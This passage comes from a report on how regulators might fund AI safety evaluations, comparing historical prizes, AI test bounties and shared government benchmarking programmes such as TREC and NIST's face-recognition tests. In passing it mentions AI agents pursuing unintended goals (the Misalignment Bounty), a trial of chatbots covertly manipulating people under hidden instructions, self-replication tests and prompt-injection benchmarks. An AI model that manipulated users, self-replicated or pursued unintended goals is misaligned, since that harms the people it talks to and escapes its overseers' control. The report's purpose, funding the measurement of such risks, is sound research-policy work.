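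The fund covers topics including preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping humans in control of autonomous AI. A funded project could either build a new safeguard or measure whether an existing one works, so a regulator can't count the whole £5 million as funding for evaluations.

AISI's other programmes have different main purposes. Its systemic safety grants concern how society and its infrastructure cope with AI, and its Alignment Project supports research on making models pursue the goals people intend. Either may also produce a useful test. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, came closer to a targeted grant for measurement in November 2023. It invited proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks, though not of how the agents affect people.

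The Challenge Fund's £200,000 ceiling also limits which evaluations researchers can propose. A trial that could detect a 1-point shift in opinion would use nearly all of it on payments to participants. The less sensitive trial in the draft specification would fit, since running it in two laboratories would cost £98,000 for participants and leave about £100,000 for staff. But a grant of that size would mainly attract people who already run such trials, because a group whose current research is one standard deviation away would want several times as much.

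Beaumont reports that AISI's funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals. This shows that many researchers want the money, but it is little evidence of whether the grants produced measurements that anybody used. The measurements he highlights elsewhere in his review, such as a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants, come from AISI's own research.

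AISI could use the rejected proposals to help judge its grants. If it kept the reviewers' scores, it could follow the applicants who narrowly missed funding and see how many built their evaluation anyway, much as Howell and colleagues did with the Air Force's losing firms. A few dozen awards would be too few for a reliable statistical estimate. The comparison could still reveal an obvious failure, for instance if most of the rejected groups finished similar tests without the grant, or if no regulator had used any of the funded tests two years later.

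## Prizes, bounties and challenge competitions

Entrants bear the cost of failing to win a prize, so they have to believe that winning is worth the attempt. Some of the best evidence on how people respond to prizes comes from an English farming society that offered them for ploughs and reaping machines for a century and kept good records.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year and offered prizes for new farm implements and machines. It published the list of prizes a year ahead, so inventors knew what to work on. Engineers tested the entries, often on a working farm. For the plough trials, the society's consulting engineer invented an instrument that measured how hard the horses had to pull. The judges withheld a prize if no machine was good enough. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal offered for a sheaf-binding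 machine, and a year later they awarded it to the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick for an improved version of his entry.

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) sorted 15,032 prize entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 into 12 categories and compared them with British patents. They also counted the patents whose owners paid a £50 renewal fee by the end of the third year, since few inventors would pay that much to keep a worthless patent.

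A simple comparison of prizes and patents would be misleading, because the society may offer prizes for machines that are already improving quickly, such as steam engines, and patents on those would have risen anyway. Between 1856 and 1872 the society happened to avoid this problem. It had more entries than it could test, so it set a three-year rotation: tillage and drainage in one year, cultivation and harvesting in the next, and the preparation of crops and cattle feed in the third. Because the rotation was fixed in 1855, the choice of prizes could not respond to later changes in which machines were popular. If patents on harvesting machines rose whenever their turn came round, the prizes were probably the reason.

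Brunt and colleagues estimated the effect with a model of the form

expected count = exp(γ₁ × log of prize money + γ₂ × medals + category effect + year effect + category trend)

where the count is the number of entries or patents in one category in one year. The category effect allows for some kinds of machine always attracting more inventors, and the year effect for good and bad years that affected everyone.

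| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much money | +7% | Less than +1% |
| One more medal | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% |

Patents valuable enough to renew rose more than other patents in the rotation years, by 18% for each extra medal and 23% for a gold medal.

The evidence is fairly convincing that prizes increased entries, but less convincing that they increased inventions. Over the whole century, prizes had no statistically significant effect on patents. An effect appears only in the rotation years, which included just 16 shows, and some of the medal estimates weaken once the model also includes prize money. Brunt and colleagues expected the popularity of certain fields to exaggerate the effect in the other years, so it is odd that they found none there. They suggest the rotation worked better because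 inventors had longer to prepare. Inventors may also have delayed their patents until their category's turn, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

Money seems to have mattered less than recognition. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the sale price of a single machine. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, while making each prize larger did not attract more people. Winners could advertise the society's approval to farmers, which was probably worth more to them than the cash.

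A regulator can honor the winner of a competition by announcing that it will use the winning test. This costs the regulator little money, but it needs to check the test carefully first to avoid endorsing a weak measurement.

### Did the prizes redirect inventors?

Brunt and colleagues asked whether prizes increased the total amount of invention. If a prize for ploughs merely drew inventors away from threshing machines, the country may have gained little. But a prize for a missing evaluation would succeed even if it only redirected researchers, for example from writing question sets to measuring manipulation.

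The working paper found little sign of such movement. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice between 1856 and 1872, 95 changed category, and a prize in another category didn't make switching significantly more likely. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the society's contests. In one estimate, the offer of a gold medal raised their renewed patents by 36%. The working paper concluded that redirected effort could not explain the gain, but the abstract of the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, attributes part of the gain to redirection.

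If the working paper is right, the prizes mostly encouraged people who already made that kind of machine, or brought in newcomers, so a regulator should expect little from a prize on a subject that hardly anyone studies. The published version implies that some inventors did switch from other kinds of machine, which is more encouraging. Neither version shows that a prize can draw many specialists into an unfamiliar field. The NIH evidence on grants also suggests that most of the response comes from people already close to the topic.

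### Prizes that attracted the wrong entries

The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, had much less success. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, examined about 2,500 of its awards. Between 1754 and 1782, the society proposed 5,932 prizes and paid about a third of them. It paid out £28,214 of the £150,329 it offered, or 19%. More than half of that money went to painting, sculpture and other "polite arts", although these made up only 12% of the amount offered.

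The society chose some of its prizes badly. In 1795 it offered premiums for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over the work. It also offered a gold medal for a standard measure of sweetness, which Khan counts among the trivial or nonsensical prizes. The society had trouble checking entries too. In the 1760s it paid two winners for methods of making a red dye, and neither had the desired effect.

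Khan's main explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the offer mostly attracted people with little to lose by accepting it. The society refused to reward patented inventions, so anyone with a valuable idea had a reason to stay away. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, gave up 20 guineas for his improved window shutters because he preferred a patent. Khan also found that fields in which the society gave medals tended to have fewer patents in the long run, but this may be because the society deliberately supported work the market neglected, much as a regulator does when it pays for a missing evaluation.

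The farming society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, and it attracted many of the important agricultural machines of the period. For an AI researcher, the equivalent of a patent is a publication, so the best researchers may avoid a contest that requires complete secrecy and write a paper elsewhere. The funder could let entrants publish their method and a sample of the questions, and keep only the remaining questions secret.

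The Longitude Prize shows the danger of vague conditions. In 1714, Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem with an accurate clock in the 1750s but, according to Brunt and colleagues, had to wait until 1773 for partial payment after a bitter dispute over the terms. Khan says the prize was never paid, which can also be right because Parliament made the 1773 payment separately and nobody formally won the prize. A funder can reduce the risk of such a dispute by publishing its acceptance test before anyone starts work.

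### How much an entrant will spend

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which spending buys tickets. If one entrant spends x and all the others together spend Y, that entrant wins with probability x/(x + Y). With a prize of V, the expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x

The entrant keeps spending until another pound adds only a pound to the expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equally good entrants and all spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and the equation becomes

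x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a £100,000 prize and ten entrants, each entrant spends £9,000. The last column of the table shows how large the prize would have to be for each entrant to spend £49,000, the cost of paying participants in the draft trial of covert manipulation.

| Entrants | Each spends, for a £100,000 prize | All spend together | Prize needed for each to spend £49,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £25,000 | £50,000 | £196,000 |
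| 3 | £22,222 | £66,667 | £220,500 |
| 5 | £16,000 | £80,000 | £306,250 |
| 10 | £9,000 | £90,000 | £544,444 |

More entrants raise total spending but lower what each one spends. This is fine if the regulator wants many cheap ideas, but a serious problem if each entry needs thousands of paid participants. With ten entrants, the regulator would pay over half a million pounds for ten trials when it needed two.

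The formula ignores everything a winner gains besides the prize. Brunt and colleagues mention the X Prize for private spaceflight, in which 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for $10 million. The formula would predict total spending of $9.6 million. The teams must have expected publicity, investment or future customers, and some of them may have just wanted to build a spacecraft. A team that measures covert manipulation can expect a paper and perhaps some consulting work. Unless a regulator creates demand for the test, the formula will probably predict spending on evaluations more accurately than it does spending on spacecraft.

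### DARPA's challenge competitions

DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered $1 million in 2004 for the driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

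The contest benefited its participants and helped create an industry, but the military gained less than it had hoped for. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and engineers from rival teams joined him. Nobody knows how much later driverless cars would have arrived without the races. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces did not come close.

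DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded autonomous systems that find and patch security flaws in software. Carney explains in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the contest used well-known open-source projects, on which much critical infrastructure depends. DARPA paid each of the seven finalists $2 million after the semi-final in 2024, then gave the top three $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million after the final in August 2025.

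In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA offered more money for using them in critical software.

DARPA designed the tests in these contests, and the entrants built the machines that took them. A regulator that needs an evaluation would instead be asking entrants to design the test. Judges can easily see which vehicle crosses a desert first, but they would find it much harder to decide which of ten courses best shows whether a vehicle is safe.

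A contest between AI systems can still produce a useful test as a by-product if the organisers keep the tasks and run them on later systems. But the organisers then have to pay for the test in addition to the prizes, which go to the developers of the winning systems.

### Contests to build AI tests

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked entrants to build tests of important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, an unusually clear criterion for judging entries. Larger models usually do better, and the organisers thought the exceptions might reveal flaws in how developers train them. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, results from several sizes of GPT-3 and an argument for why the task mattered (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

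The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Entrants had never used these models, so they could not have chosen examples to suit the models' quirks. Paid workers also answered at least 50 examples from each winning task, and agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. Without such a check, an entrant could produce the desired result by labelling true statements as false. It also helped that the contest had two rounds, so people could use reviewers' comments to improve a first entry and resubmit it.

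The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000: ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in all, but no second prizes or grand prize. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, the announcement, explains that the entries did not reveal the major long-term problems that would have justified the grand prize. According to Communications of the ACM, the entries did not show strongly enough that failing the task would matter in the real world.

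The prize produced 11 working public datasets at $5,000 each, plus the cost of running the contest. Researchers used them to study how performance changes with model size, but no regulator seems to have adopted one. Some results also became outdated quickly. McKenzie and colleagues report that performance on several winning tasks improved again when researchers tested a larger model. A regulator that had used these tests to claim that bigger models are worse would soon have had to withdraw the claim.

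SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, drew nearly 100 submissions, according to the center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which also announced the winners. Three benchmarks won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, which used the full $250,000 prize pool.

At least two of the winners were already successful. The British institute, its American counterpart and Anthropic had all used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, before the prizes were announced. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, a law student and several computer science students created Cybench with guidance from professors of law and computer science. AgentDojo was one of the benchmarks for prompt injection. Its developers had released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading conference before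 it won, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*.

Cybench's adoption is weak evidence that the prize caused anyone to build it. The contest opened in March 2024, according to *USD250K in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, so it could have encouraged some teams. But the expected prize was only about $2,500 per entry, which would hardly pay for a serious benchmark, and many entrants had probably planned to publish their work anyway.

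The judging criteria also favoured convenient tests. Judges considered how easily someone could evaluate the measurements, and the organisers praised the first-prize winners partly for using large datasets. The eight winners cover hacking, attacks on models, deceptive training, self-knowledge and laboratory protocols, but none measures how a model affects the people who talk to it. A funder that wants human trials should not give entries points for being easy to run.

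An award for existing work can change what researchers study. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined more than 11,000 scientific topics and compared those linked to a prize with similar topics that had none. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new researchers than the similar topics. Funding did not explain the difference. Growth was stronger when the prize was specific to one discipline, honoured recent work or came with money.

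The comparison can't rule out that prize committees recognised topics that were about to grow anyway. Still, it suggests that a regulator that already has one good test of a neglected risk could, at low cost, encourage more work on that risk by giving the test's developers a public award soon after they publish it. More papers on the topic would help only if some contained valid measurements.

### Paying for each task

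A bounty suits work that a funder can divide into small pieces. To build a large and varied collection of tasks for testing AI agents, METR offered $300 for each hour a skilled professional would need to complete a task, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000. Especially good tasks could earn up to 50% more.

Because this rate depends on a task's difficulty rather than the time spent writing it, someone who finds a quick way to build a hard task earns more per hour of work. People could cheat by padding a task with repetition, so METR reserved the right to pay less for similar steps and didn't count time spent waiting for a computer. It also paid the full rate only for the parts of a task with evidence that they worked, usually from a person who had tried the task.

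METR asked contributors to keep their tasks off the public web so that models could not learn them in training. Contributors therefore gave up most of the academic credit for their work. In return, METR offered them cash, a mention in the documentation and possibly a faster route to a job.

METR paid out more than $100,000. At the basic rate, that buys about 330 hours of tasks, or 33 ten-hour tasks. The bounty guide does not give the number of tasks accepted. METR was buying them for its own test suite, so it did not have to find a user for them afterwards. It stopped taking new submissions on 18 November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason but invites people to apply for contract work on tasks instead. This suggests METR still needed tasks and preferred to choose who built them.

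AISI, the British institute, opened its own bounty in the same month. It asked for tests of what AI systems can do autonomously, such as copying themselves across the internet, and for scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools. Applicants first submitted a design. If AISI liked an evaluation design, it gave the applicant £2,000 for computing and commented on the work as it progressed. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total.

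AISI paid for the developer's time, while METR paid for the length of the task. AISI's method is fairer to someone whose test is slow to build but quick to run, such as a short task in an elaborate simulated network. But it gives the developer less reason to work efficiently, so the funder has to judge whether the hours were reasonable.

AISI received more interest than it expected and moved the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December. The final deadline for finished work was 15 March 2025. There seems to be no public count of the tests AISI accepted, paid for or used. AISI introduced RepliBench, its benchmark for self-replication, the month after the final deadline, but the timing alone is no evidence that any of its tasks came from the bounty. AISI could show what the bounty produced by publishing the number of designs it received, tests it accepted and tests still in use a year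 later, without revealing any dangerous questions.

The Misalignment Bounty, which Palisade Research ran for five weeks in 2025, drew far more entries for far less money. Palisade asked for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750. An AI model judged the entries first, and people then reviewed the examples. Each entry came in a self-contained software package, so the organisers could run it themselves.

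The small payments worked because an entry could be a single prompt and a few files. But the criteria included "viral potential", and entrants could keep revising a scenario until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. A regulator cannot estimate how often agents misbehave from nine striking cases, though a test developer could get ideas from them for what to measure.

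| Programme | Payment | Entries | Result | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $5,000 per winner; larger prizes unclaimed | 99 | 11 datasets for $55,000 | Research on model size |
| METR's task bounty, closed in 2024 | $300 per task-hour | Not stated in the guide | Tasks worth more than $100,000 | METR's own test suite |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $20,000 or $50,000 per winner | Nearly 100 | 8 benchmarks for $250,000 | US and UK institutes and Anthropic used Cybench before it won |
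| AISI's bounty, 2024–25 | Typically £3,000 to £15,000 per task | No public count found | No public count found | No public record found |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | $250 to $1,000 per winner | 295 | 9 examples for $3,750 | Public collection of examples |

None of these programmes had a comparison group, so the table can't show how many of the tests would have existed without the money. The clearest examples of tests being used are METR's tasks and Cybench. METR had decided to use good tasks before anyone built them, and Cybench had users before it won a prize.

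A one-off payment also leaves nobody responsible for maintaining the test. Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests whose users include AISI, CAISI and METR, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. Even so, its maintainers were looking for money on a crowdfunding site. A funder could hold back part of a prize for a year and pay it only if the test still runs on current models.

### Separating the design from the trial

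A funder can remove the barrier of entry costs by paying them. Amazon did this in a contest in which some university teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* explains that the company selected ten teams and funded them to compete. Each received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus cloud computing credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The sponsorship totaled $2.5 million before any prizes, so the program was in effect a set of grants followed by a contest.

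A regulator would spend less if it held a contest for the design of an expensive trial and then paid only the winner to run it. Suppose it offers £20,000 for the best protocol for measuring covert manipulation, and ten teams enter. By the contest formula, each team spends about £1,800, enough for a few days of a researcher's time. The regulator then pays the winner £150,000 to run the trial, the amount assumed earlier for a group that already does such work. The regulator spends £170,000 in total, whereas a prize large enough to get ten teams to run the trial at their own expense would have to be more than £544,000. The promise of the £150,000 would also make winning more attractive, so teams might spend more than £1,800 on their designs.

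The judges would have to choose between protocols without seeing results. They could ask each team to state the smallest effect its trial could detect and the trial's cost, and give the best two or three designs a few thousand pounds for a pilot. Even with 40 people, too few to measure a 2-point change of opinion, a pilot can show whether the chatbot strays from its hidden instructions and whether participants notice what it is doing. Either problem could ruin a trial with thousands of people.

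## Government programmes that repeat a shared test

Some government bodies have run the same kind of test for decades, whereas a contest usually ends when the organiser pays the winner. In a shared test programme, a sponsor names a task, and an organiser supplies common data and a scoring method. Participants run their systems on unseen test data and submit the results, or hand over their software for the organiser to run. The organiser scores everyone the same way. Participants then meet to discuss what worked, and the organiser prepares new data or a harder task for the next round.

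This division of labour suits a regulator that lacks a measurement, because the organiser builds the test and keeps it afterwards. DARPA's driverless races also had a common test, but they ended after a few rounds. A repeated programme needs a steady budget and a reason for people to keep taking part.

### How DARPA revived speech research

DARPA first used this approach in a field that funders had stopped trusting. In 1966 the ALPAC report, written by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. The report recommended basic research on language and computers instead. In 1969 the committee's chairman, the Bell Laboratories executive John Pierce, attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and complained that nobody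 learned anything because researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways.

Liberman (2010) writes in *Fred Jelinek* that the letter did even more damage than the report. Most American groups outside IBM either left the field or limited themselves to small problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker.

Jelinek's group at IBM answered Pierce's complaint by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, with a score that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne adopted this method when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, and used it to compare research groups as well as algorithms. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give some of the credit to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears. In 1985, Sears had proposed a competition in which the winner would get the grant and everyone would have to share their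 methods.

The first competition, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University submitted a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN submitted a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sequence of sounds and words is. BBN's statistical model, of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won clearly.

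The score was crude. The usual measure in speech recognition is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

If someone says "do not stop the machine" and the system writes "do stop a machine", it has made two errors in five words, an error rate of 40%. Losing "not" reverses the meaning, but it counts no more than writing "a" for "the". Even so, the score settled a dispute that years of argument had failed to resolve.

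Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman argues that the method made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, because DARPA supplied a clear task and the data. The method also produced evidence of gradual progress, which DARPA could use to justify stable funding for decades before the technology was commercially important. DARPA later extended the approach to translation, text retrieval and summarisation.

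It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests. Liberman worked in the field and was writing an obituary of a colleague he admired. Koch and Peterson interviewed him, so their account is not fully independent of his. Computers also became much faster in this period. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but one of BBN's scientists told Koch and Peterson that earlier machines had been too weak to train them. The tests probably did more to show which method worked and to sustain funding than to produce the method.

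DARPA could also require researchers who wanted its grants to take the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of shared tests partly to DARPA's authority and resources. Many regulators lack this advantage, and one that doesn't fund the participants has to offer them something else, such as data they can't get elsewhere or a result that counts towards compliance.

### How shared scores can narrow a field

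Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarking eventually made AI research too uniform. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. In 2012 a neural network won a competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by a wide margin. Papers on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stagnated.

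They argue that a researcher who needs a record score to get published will play it safe by slightly improving the current best method. Papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the amount of training data, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced them. Researchers had less reason to work on methods that were easier to explain or needed less computing power.

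The history only partly supports this argument. AI researchers used benchmarks for about 25 years before deep learning took over, and several rival methods flourished during that time. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and they also attribute deep learning's dominance to cheap parallel chips, huge datasets and technology companies with the money to build ever larger models. Deep learning was also better at many tasks people cared about. Shared scores probably strengthened a trend that had other causes.

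A regulator may want to narrow a field's attention to direct research towards a neglected measurement. But developers may then neglect whatever the score leaves out. For example, if a test rewards a model only for refusing dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The organiser can prevent this by also publishing a second score for answering harmless requests.

### TREC, the text-retrieval programme

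NIST's best-studied shared test is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992. Wayne had asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a large document collection for a DARPA programme. She suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare search methods. TREC's first collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection then in common use.

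A TREC test collection consists of documents, descriptions of what a user wants to find, and judgements of which documents are relevant. For the main task, NIST's assessors wrote 50 new search topics each year, according to UMBC's lecture slides *Test Collections*. Participants then searched the documents and sent in ranked lists.

Judging every document for every topic would have taken 37.5 million decisions, so assessors judged only the documents that participants had ranked highly and counted the rest as irrelevant. As a result, a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones missed. The collection is more reliable if participants use many different methods.

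One of TREC's standard scores is average precision. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and fifth. The share of relevant documents among those ranked up to each of these positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which averages to 0.76. If the system had ranked them eighth, ninth and tenth, the score would be 0.22. Averaging this score over all 50 topics gives one number for each system.

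From 1994 NIST added separate "tracks" for new problems, which later included video, spam and legal documents. Not every track ran every year, so NIST could add a measurement when someone needed it and drop one that had served its purpose, without building a new community each time.

### What TREC was worth

NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the programme's costs and benefits. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) used a survey to ask researchers directly how much value they had received from TREC, a method called contingent valuation. They measured the benefits against a scenario in which neither NIST nor any other public agency had supported TREC. They received 404 responses but used only the 93 from the United States in their estimates.

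| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents' benefits only | Scaled up to the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Total costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost, discounted at 7% a year | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The exact ratios are not very reliable. Almost all the respondents had used TREC's collections, and 83% had attended a workshop, so people who had found the programme useless were probably missing from the survey. The respondents also had reason to want it to continue. But their employers accounted for 58% of American companies' research spending in the field and 47% of universities', and the lower ratio excludes any benefit to the public. Respondents would have had to overstate the benefits more than threefold for the costs to exceed them.

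A more serious doubt is whether someone else would eventually have built a similar test. Rowe and colleagues report that no other organisation was working on the problem at the time, but one might have started later. If an equally good programme would otherwise have started in 1997, TREC's contribution would be only the benefits from 1992 to 1996. These were about $13.4 million for the respondents alone, against costs of about $7.2 million up to that point. That is almost $2 of benefit for every dollar spent, before discounting, but much less than the headline figures.

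Rowe and colleagues also estimated that TREC saved American internet users up to 3.15 billion hours between 1999 and 2009. They were right to leave this out of the ratios, because it depends on researchers' guesses that web searchers could find information "215% faster" by 2009 and that TREC caused 32% of the improvement. In the report, "215% faster" means taking about half the time, though it would normally mean less than a third. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC but told the researchers that it had influenced web search less since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies.

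Rowe and colleagues cite firmer evidence from a 1997 analysis. The 1997 researchers ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly. Their own system had improved by an average of 20–25% a year. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of TREC, but it can't show how much the systems would have improved without it.

The survey shows that people used the programme's products widely. Of the American respondents, 75% had published papers using TREC collections, and 71% had applied its evaluation methods to other data. NIST and its partners spent about $1.5 million a year on average. This is cheap for a test that many groups share, but the cost recurs every year.

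### Face recognition and error rates across groups

An organiser can also add a measurement that participants did not ask for. NIST runs a continuing test of face recognition software. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers can't see. For years the results mainly helped buyers and developers compare overall accuracy. Policymakers also needed to know whether the software made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and developers had not supplied comparable figures.

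In December 2019 NIST published what it called a first-of-its-kind study of this question. It covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST already had the software, the photographs, and records of people's age, sex, and race or country of birth, so it didn't have to persuade developers to run a new test.

The study distinguished false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, from false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest among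 Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces.

An overall accuracy score can hide a difference of this size and make a system look much safer than it is for the worst-affected group. If the system wrongly accepts one Eastern European impostor in 100,000, a factor of 100 means it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 from that group.

The results were different when software searched for one face in a large database, as police do. False positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, notes that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. A buyer may therefore not have to accept more errors overall to get a fairer system. This part of the study used a single database of 1.6 million American mugshots,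 so the result may not hold for other photographs.

According to HSToday, lead researcher Patrick Grother said the study found demographic differences in most of the algorithms. The study didn't explore their causes, and measuring the differences doesn't oblige anyone to reduce them. But NIST kept measuring them. It published another report in 2022, and its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table of results by age, sex and race that NIST last updated in March 2025. A regulator can use the updated results to check whether newer software does better, which would be impossible with a single study.

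An AI regulator could save money in the same way by adding to existing tests. The effects of manipulation can vary between countries, so an organiser that already ran manipulation trials could require separate results for each country if it recruited enough people in each. NIST had millions of photographs to divide into groups, but a trial with 2,450 people per arm would have only about 490 per arm in each of five countries.

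### Reference materials and a fixed model for comparison

A government body can also supply a reference material with known properties and let laboratories test themselves against it. Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that NIST hosts, does this for DNA sequencing. NIST sells vials of DNA from a few people whose genomes the consortium has studied in great detail, and publishes a benchmark list of the variants in those genomes. A laboratory sequences the DNA and compares its results with the list. The US Food and Drug Administration used the same genomes in public accuracy challenges in 2016, which gave laboratories and the regulator a common reference for discussing errors. NIST's *AITE Overview* credits genome benchmarks with a fundamental role in developing sequencing technology and validating clinical tests.

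The closest equivalent for AI evaluations might be a reference model whose weights never change. Each laboratory would run its procedure on this model before testing a new one. If two laboratories measured very different effects on the reference model, the regulator would know that the difference came from the laboratories.

A fixed reference model could also make trials of covert manipulation cheaper. In the draft specification, each model needs its own control group. If all the models in a yearly round shared one control group that talked to the reference model, testing five models would take six groups instead of ten. With 2,450 people per group paid £10 each, payments would fall from £245,000 to £147,000. The trials would then compare each model with the reference model, so the regulator would have to rewrite its threshold. An unusual control group would also distort all five results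 in the same direction, which is a reason to make that group larger than the others.

No AI model is as stable a reference as a vial of DNA, because people's habits change and a chatbot from 2026 may seem clumsy by 2029. The organiser would have to introduce a new reference model every few years and run it alongside the old one for at least one round.

### Shared tests and measurement work in 2026

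NIST launched a shared programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It uses sequestered test data, which the organiser keeps secret so that nobody can train on it. According to the road map published at the launch (NIST, 2026), outside data providers can contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Outside model providers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST publishes each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

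The programme's first three tasks test whether a model can interpret images, not whether it is safe, although Defense One (2026) described the programme as focused on "AI model safety analysis". The first task is to read images that help scientists tune quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. The second is to check variants in images of genome data. The third is to spot emergencies in images, which concerns public safety rather than risks from the model itself.

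The third task does have a scoring method that a safety regulator could borrow. NIST uses a detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms and lets the organiser decide how much each counts. For example, a regulator screening models could count a missed danger 50 times as much as a false alarm.

The other government work differs in how much it has to do with safety:

| Work | What it covers | Connection with safety |
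|---|---|---|
| AITE | Quantum dots, genome variants and emergencies in images | None in the first three tasks |
| NIST's GenAI evaluations | Generated text, images, video and code, including deepfakes | Partial, mainly through deepfakes |
| TEVV-Athlon | A draft method for building an evaluation of any AI system | Depends on what the user decides to test |
| CAISI's guidance | Automated benchmarks, statistics and monitoring after release | Indirect, since it can improve safety tests along with others |
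| CAISI's own evaluations | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; attacks on agents; also mathematics, reasoning and software engineering | Direct for the first two groups |
| International network | Agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations | Indirect |

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the draft method. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The method could help a regulator write a specification, but it doesn't supply a test or a passing score. NIST accepted comments until 6 October.

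CAISI, the US centre at NIST, publishes guidance and tests models itself. A March presentation by NIST lists three recent documents, on automated benchmarks, statistical models for evaluations and monitoring after release. Newer pages call the centre CAISSI, because an executive order of September 2026 told NIST to adopt the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's national-security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These overlap with two of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The other two are manipulation and loss of control. The centre examines foreign influence through adversaries' models, which is much narrower than manipulation by any model, and it doesn't list loss of control.

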